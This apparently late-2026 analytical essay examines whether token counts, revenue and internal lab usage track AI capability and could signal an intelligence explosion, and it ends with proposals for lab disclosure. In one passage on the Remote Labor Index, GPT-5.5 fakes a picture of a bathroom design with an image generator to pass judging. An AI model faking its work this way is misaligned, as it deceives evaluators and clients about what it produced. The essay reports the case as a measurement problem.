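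Customers may have needed months to discover what Opus 4.5 could do, so part of the spring's revenue may have reflected an improvement from the previous autumn.

OpenRouter's traffic and Anthropic's revenue grew fastest at different times. OpenRouter's traffic grew fivefold from early December to March, then only about 15% from March to late May, while Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. From late May to late November, OpenRouter's traffic grew eightfold, although Anthropic's growth had slowed by then. If we measured AI progress by OpenRouter's traffic alone, we would conclude that AI barely improved in the spring, when Anthropic's revenue alone would suggest it was improving fastest.

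### Growth without better models

Lower prices can raise use even if no model improves. Dataconomy describes free offers that increased the number of tokens going to MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model. M2.5 was capable, scoring 80.2% on a software engineering benchmark against 80.8% for Opus 4.6, but the extra use caused by the free offers isn't evidence of that capability.

Better distribution can have the same effect. If a company adds a year-old model to an app that 100 million people already have, and a tenth of those people use 5,000 tokens a day, its monthly token count rises by 1.5 trillion. Google's search summaries work roughly like this on a larger scale, and the model behind them doesn't have to be Google's best.

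Both effects helped open-weight models on OpenRouter. Their share of tokens was 31% in early December 2025, 73% in the week of November 9, 2026, and 78% two weeks later. Multiplying the first and last shares by OpenRouter's weekly totals gives:

| | Week of December 1, 2025 | Week of November 23, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 1.7 trillion tokens | 195 trillion tokens | about 116-fold |
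| Closed models | 3.7 trillion tokens | 55 trillion tokens | about 15-fold |

About four-fifths of the added tokens therefore went to open-weight models. This also happened on a service similar to OpenRouter from the software company Vercel. Open-weight models handled 56% of that service's tokens in August, when its average price per token fell 23% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

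Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the gap had averaged about four months since January, or 8 points on its index, comparable to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla used METR's task lengths to estimate a gap of 4.4 months.

The most popular models aren't necessarily the best open-weight ones. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, with 77.8 trillion tokens a week. The next two models were also called "Flash", a name developers usually give to small, fast models. Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth, and the stronger Fable 5.2 wasn't in the top four. The leading model's traffic had fallen 28%, presumably from the week before, though the model probably hadn't become less capable.

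Still, better open-weight models account for some of the growth. According to OpenRouter, only a few developers had models that worked well as agents in January and February 2026, and open-weight models reached that level later in the year. Mozilla concludes that both open-weight and closed models are good enough for tasks that would take a person under eight hours. A customer with two-hour tasks then has little reason to pay for the best model. The autumn's token growth was therefore partly evidence of progress, though the leading closed models had made the same progress some months earlier.

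Spending gives more weight to the best models than token counts do, and closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Many of their customers switched to much cheaper models. Those who stayed presumably thought the closed models were better at their tasks, although some may have stayed out of habit or because their companies required approved suppliers.

### When ability rises and tokens fall

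A better model can also reduce the number of tokens that people use. Take an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each step. A company gives it 1,000 bugs and allows one attempt at each. The new model fixes more of the bugs and needs fewer steps:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | 100 | 60 |
| Tokens read per attempt | 5.45 million | 2.07 million |
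| Tokens read for all 1,000 bugs | 5.45 billion | 2.07 billion |
| Bugs fixed | 500 | 800 |
| Tokens read per fixed bug | 10.9 million | 2.6 million |

The new model fixes 60% more bugs while reading 62% fewer tokens. Even if its developer charged twice as much per token, revenue from this customer would fall by 24%. Token use would return to its old level only if the customer gave the model 2.6 times as much work. The customer may well do so, because jobs that used to fail are now worth trying, but that could take months.

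A more capable model can cost less. Anthropic released Opus 5 after its premium model, Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. A customer who switched to Opus 5 for one of those tasks would get better results and pay Anthropic less.

Usage figures also miss models that customers can't use yet. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, an unreleased model from November scored 186.3, while Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An internal model from September scored 181.8, so Anthropic had a stronger model for more than a month before it released Fable 5.2 on November 9.

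These scores come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan also wrote that better methods for building models (algorithmic progress) have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

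By Denain and Wu's formula, a training run of that size, 10²⁶ calculations, would cost roughly $225 million on H100 chips at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. That is 2% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, so a big improvement in ability could come from a run too small to stand out in a company's spending. Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to find better methods. But if better methods drive most of the progress, neither a data center's size nor its token output directly shows how good the next model will be.

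### Usage and direct measures of ability

Over roughly the year to autumn 2026, both usage and direct measures of ability rose:

| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result on the Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 39 percentage points |
| High score on Epoch AI's index | 154 (November 2025) | 166 (September 2026) | 12 points |
| Google's API tokens | 7 billion a minute (October 2025) | nearly 32 billion a minute (October 2026) | 4.6-fold |
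| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | about $1.4 billion (Q3 2025) | $17.0 billion (Q3 2026) | 12-fold |
| OpenRouter's weekly tokens | 5.4 trillion (December 2025) | 250 trillion (November 2026) | 46-fold |

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as 3D models, animations and floor plans. Human judges compare each result with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The starting figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

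The two scores on Epoch AI's index are for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. The first is from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the second is from its *AI software progress*. Epoch AI changed its method in November 2026, so later scores may not be fully comparable.

The sizes of these changes don't show which usage figure is closest to ability. The Remote Labor Index can't go above 100%, so from 41.3% it can rise at most another 2.4-fold, while token counts have no such limit. Epoch AI's index has no natural zero. Its developers scale it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and they could add 1,000 to every score without losing any information about the models. Calling GPT-6 Astra 8% more capable than Gemini 3 Pro would therefore be meaningless.

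METR measures task length in hours, so multiplying makes more sense there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original series. That would be eightfold growth in a year, between Google's 4.6-fold and Anthropic's 12-fold, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. An agent that takes eight times as many steps rereads roughly 64 times as many tokens unless it drops old material. Token use could therefore grow much faster than task length even if customers gave agents the same number of tasks.

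The timing of revenue growth is more informative than its size, and it poorly matches the timing of capability gains. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 points between October 2025 and about June 2026, when Fable 5 reached 15.8%. It then rose by another 25 points by November. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly sixfold between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when agents were still failing most of the index's projects, and its growth slowed as the scores rose faster.

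This is partly because customers generally pay for agents only once they are reliable enough to be useful. By early 2026, companies could already rely on coding agents for a lot of work, but few clients would pay for a floor plan from an agent that failed nine times out of ten. Revenue therefore followed agents' ability in one profitable field rather than across remote work in general.

Some of the rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% may also have come from more computing and a better setup rather than the models themselves. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, added a second agent to criticize the first one's work, and allowed $50 of spending per project, or $150 with the more expensive Fable 5.

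Google's token counts match the direct measures of AI ability no better than Anthropic's revenue does. Growth in Google's monthly total slowed sharply in the year to May 2026, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found no similar slowdown in ability. Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of its four measures, with scores rising two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others. The exception was a machine learning test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

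Direct measures of capability are also incomplete. The three that accelerated rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results. METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's staff found none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

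Revenue has an advantage over benchmarks because customers also buy work that benchmarks don't cover. If a model gets high scores but is frustrating to use, its developer will probably lose sales.

### Do companies get results?

People may pay for AI that doesn't help them much. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* recounts a randomized trial by METR in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Afterwards, the developers still believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, so their willingness to use the tools would have been misleading evidence of their value. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current models, but users could make the same mistake about any tool whose benefits are hard to measure.

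Surveys show that AI is widely used but that its benefits are much less certain. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). Use could therefore keep growing for years even if models didn't improve. If the share of employees using AI daily rose from 16% to 48%, and each new daily user needed as many tokens as the existing ones, daily users' total token use would triple.

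McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as the year before. Yet Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from one of Anthropic's investors, estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI in 2026, more than four times as much as in 2025.

The extra money may still have produced gains. McKinsey's figure is a share of companies, so one that increased its gain from $1 million to $10 million would count once in both years. Competition may also force companies to pass their savings on to customers as lower prices, which helps customers without raising profits. But if better models were quickly making AI profitable for companies that had seen no benefit before, the share should have risen. The survey suggests that much of the added spending came from companies that were already getting results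 or still waiting for them.

### Which usage figure follows ability best?

Revenue from customers who pay by usage is probably the best guide to capability among the figures companies publish. It excludes free use and gives more weight to the expensive models that people choose for difficult work. Growth in spending by existing customers is especially useful because it also excludes most of the effect of reaching new people. Total tokens are the worst guide because cached text, free offers and cheap models can all raise them a great deal.

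Even this revenue is an unreliable guide to capability over a single quarter. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best public models gained about 1.8 points a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, then about 2.5 points a month over the next three months, to Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, perhaps partly because of competition from OpenAI. Adding up several developers' revenue would remove some of the effect of competition.

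A count of tasks that customers accepted would be better evidence of capability than any of these figures, but only if people judged the work. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while an automated judge accepted 17.9%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

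Until someone publishes such a count, the best sign of a better model in usage figures is a sharp rise in existing customers' spending soon after a release, while prices hold steady. A pause in spending is much weaker evidence that progress has slowed, because customers may have switched to a cheaper model that does the same work, or the developer may not have released its best model.

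## Would usage figures show an intelligence explosion beginning?

Usage figures would probably not show the start of an intelligence explosion. It would begin with AI speeding up AI research, which is internal use. That use earns no revenue, and most published token counts leave it out or don't report it separately. Public use could grow faster, stall or stay on trend, depending on how developers divided their chips between research and customers.

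### How much AI do AI researchers use?

OpenAI has published the most about this. Its median researcher used $14 of AI a day in late March 2026, according to Tunguz. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, put the figure at over $600 by mid-August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reported $2,400 for October. The median doubled about every 26 days until August and about once a month after that, faster than even OpenRouter's traffic, which took around two months to double.

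The dollar figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers for tokens, so a switch to a more expensive model raises them even if researchers get no more done. Willison guessed that a jump during the summer came from access to an unreleased model. Agents' running time grew more slowly than the dollar figures. In August the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of one agent's running time, for every human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives 5.7 per researcher for October. This is a 1.8-fold rise, while the median researcher's use quadrupled in dollars. More expensive models could explain part of the difference, as could ordinary researchers catching up with the heaviest users.

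The agents also succeeded more often. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

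### A billion dollars that no customer pays

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of what its researchers' use would cost a customer. If the company has 2,000 researchers, which is an assumed number, and each uses the median amount on 250 days a year, the total is:

2,000 × $2,400 × 250 = $1.2 billion a year

That is about 2% of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate. Using the median for everyone ignores the heaviest users, and Udinmwen reports that top researchers use $23,000 a day. If a tenth of the staff used that much, the total would be $2.2 billion, or 4% to 5% of the run rate.

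OpenAI's own cost is lower than the list price. If it is half, the $1.2 billion of tokens costs $0.6 billion to produce. A tenfold rise over a year would add $5.4 billion to OpenAI's yearly costs and nothing to its revenue. Anthropic's computing bill rose by more than $4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, so an outsider could easily mistake the extra cost for ordinary expansion.

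Even a token count that included internal use might not reveal a rise in that use. Staff use of Google's AI developer tools grew sixfold between March and May 2026, but the increase was only about 2% of Google's total token count in May, too little to notice. Outsiders know about it only because Google published the staff figure separately.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was a much larger burst of use that brought in no revenue. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 250 eight-hour days. OpenAI's October figures imply a list price of roughly $50 per agent-hour ($2,400 divided by 5.7 eight-hour days), which would value the work at about $46 million. This estimate is rough, because it divides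 a median by an average and the mathematical work may have used a different model. But even ten times that value would be less than 1% of a year's revenue at OpenAI's run rate. The company could use as many agents on AI research for a few days without changing its accounts much.

### Does more internal use mean faster research?

Internal use can grow enormously while research speeds up only a little. Suppose agents can help with a share *c* of research work and make that part *s* times faster. If researchers have to do the rest at the old speed, then:

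overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

| Share of work agents can help with | Speed-up on that work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 50% | 100-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 5.3-fold |

Extending agents to more kinds of work therefore matters far more than having them do the same work faster. When Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated Anthropic's research speed-up, one reader responded with a similar argument. The reader argued that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and code is useless without that work, even instant coding can at most double their output.

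OpenAI also warned in its September report that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use. The company sorted the tokens from researchers' agents into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. All kinds of use had grown since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

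The best outside evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The METR staff were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

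The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. It also covered only well-specified tasks and depended on models that customers couldn't use. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

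In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's internal capability index was rising at a steady rate. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if research was getting harder and AI's help kept progress steady, or if the speed-up came after the October report.

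The technology writer Ramez Naam is more skeptical. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of the longest task a model can do with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work. At an 80% success rate, his ratios imply tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while his extrapolation from benchmarks gives almost 27 hours. An 80% success rate is a hard test, because researchers give agents vague tasks and some may be impossible. But the gap is a good reason to doubt that a doubling on well-specified tasks means a doubling in research as a whole.

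Overall, the evidence suggests that AI was already speeding up some research in 2026, particularly at Anthropic. It doesn't show that this acceleration had begun to cause further acceleration.

### Three patterns an explosion could produce

A developer that expected rapid progress from AI research would have to decide how many chips to leave for its customers. Suppose it starts with 100 units of compute, split evenly between research and customers, and has 300 units a year later. An intelligence explosion could then take any of these forms:

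| | Chips move to research | Sales pay for research | Better methods, same split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share after a year | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| R&D compute | 5.4-fold growth | 2.4-fold growth | Threefold growth |
| Compute for customers | Falls 40% | 3.6-fold growth | Threefold growth |
| Public tokens | Stall or grow slowly | Grow faster than before | Stay near their trend |
| Revenue | Stalls unless prices rise | Grows faster than before | Stays near its trend |
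| Ordinary explanation for the same pattern | Customers leave, and the developer gives their chips to research | More people adopt existing models | Research hasn't sped up |

If developers move chips from serving customers to research, public use could stall just as progress speeds up. But use could still grow if better software let each chip produce more tokens. With three times as many tokens per chip, customers would get 80% more tokens from 40% less compute. An observer would need to look at prices and usage limits to tell whether a stall came from moving chips to research or from losing customers. A developer that is turning customers away has reason to raise prices or tighten limits, while one that is losing them has reason to offer discounts.

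OpenAI's autumn looks a little like this pattern, but weak demand is the better explanation. Its revenue was flat in October and November, after the median researcher's use had quadrupled in two months. Press reports blamed a disappointing new model, not a lack of chips for customers, and the researchers' use seems much too small to have displaced enough customer traffic to stop growth.

A developer could instead sell more to finance its research. Anthropic has a reason to do this, because it has promised to pay its suppliers more over the next year than it would earn at its third-quarter pace. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", and the company claims it would lose to its rivals otherwise. But it doesn't have to rely entirely on customers. It has more than $120 billion in cash, and Epoch AI's *Will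 financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. Investors could therefore pay for a shift towards research, at least for a while.

Accelerating revenue would fit an intelligence explosion funded by AI sales, but it can also happen without one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He pointed out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

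This effect can be strong. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate changes. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it earned most of the revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by a little less than half, a pace of under fivefold a year.

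The hardest pattern to notice is one in which better methods drive progress and the division of chips stays the same. This is close to the software-driven explosion that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe. Anthropic's third quarter resembles it more than the other two patterns, since METR found faster progress that training compute didn't explain, while revenue growth slowed. But outsiders don't know how Anthropic divided its chips that quarter, and it may have moved some to research.

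Better models would eventually affect public use, but perhaps too late to serve as a warning. Suppose a developer needs three months to release a model built with faster methods, customers need two months to adopt it, and their spending takes another two months to become public. In those seven months, the developer would make 14 months of progress if research ran at twice its old speed, and almost six years of progress if it ran at ten times its old speed.

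### What could developers disclose?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed more disclosure. In its September report, OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates compute.

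*Internal use* is probably the easiest to report, because developers already count tokens. A monthly figure would have shown the surge at OpenAI as it happened. But the figure is easy to inflate, as the leaderboards at Meta and Amazon did, and a company could keep it low by classifying research agents as product development. A company-wide total would also include work that doesn't improve models, such as legal work. At OpenAI, use by the median researcher grew 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, while use by the median legal employee grew 13-fold. Token counts broken down by research phase would be more informative, especially if agents started doing much of the planning.

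*The division of compute* among research, training and inference would be the most useful figure for distinguishing the three patterns. Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute, but Epoch AI's estimates combine all three uses, so they would not change if chips moved from serving customers to research. A developer that published the division could still blur it, for example by counting an agent that both serves customers and generates training data entirely as customer inference. Clear definitions and an outside audit would make this harder.

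Broad categories can also hide large changes within research. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra, one of its most advanced models, to more secure research environments. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that the total allocation to reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%.

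The share of research that AI leads is more relevant but harder to define. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI says that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

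A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called such shares relatively useless because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team does 1,000 hours of research, and Claude adds charts and tests that would have taken people another 350 hours but that nobody would have bothered to make. If the index counted those 350 hours, Claude's share would be 26%, even though it hadn't replaced any of the team's work. A company could also raise its AI share on purpose by giving agents many low-value tasks.

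*Staff surveys* are a direct way to ask about research speed, but the answers depend on the questions. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks developers to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. That would help readers judge a survey, but employees could still overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's earlier trial did.

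*Measures of the models themselves* don't depend on who did the work. Pachocki proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Regularly published loss figures that included unreleased models would show faster progress even if usage stayed flat. But loss doesn't capture later improvements, so a developer could stay within a limit by shifting its effort to reinforcement learning.

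Any of these measures can also mislead if a company reports only which side of a threshold it is on. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research considerably faster, though less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public would have learned much more from a published estimate with its range. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

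Developers also have reasons to overstate or understate the figures. A company selling shares may want to appear close to automating research, while one that fears regulation may want to appear further away. Outside evaluators can help counter this. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and free tokens.

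Anthropic gave METR access to the evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative before publication, to keep out details that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the share of chips that goes to research, because rivals could learn little from that figure about how to build a better model.
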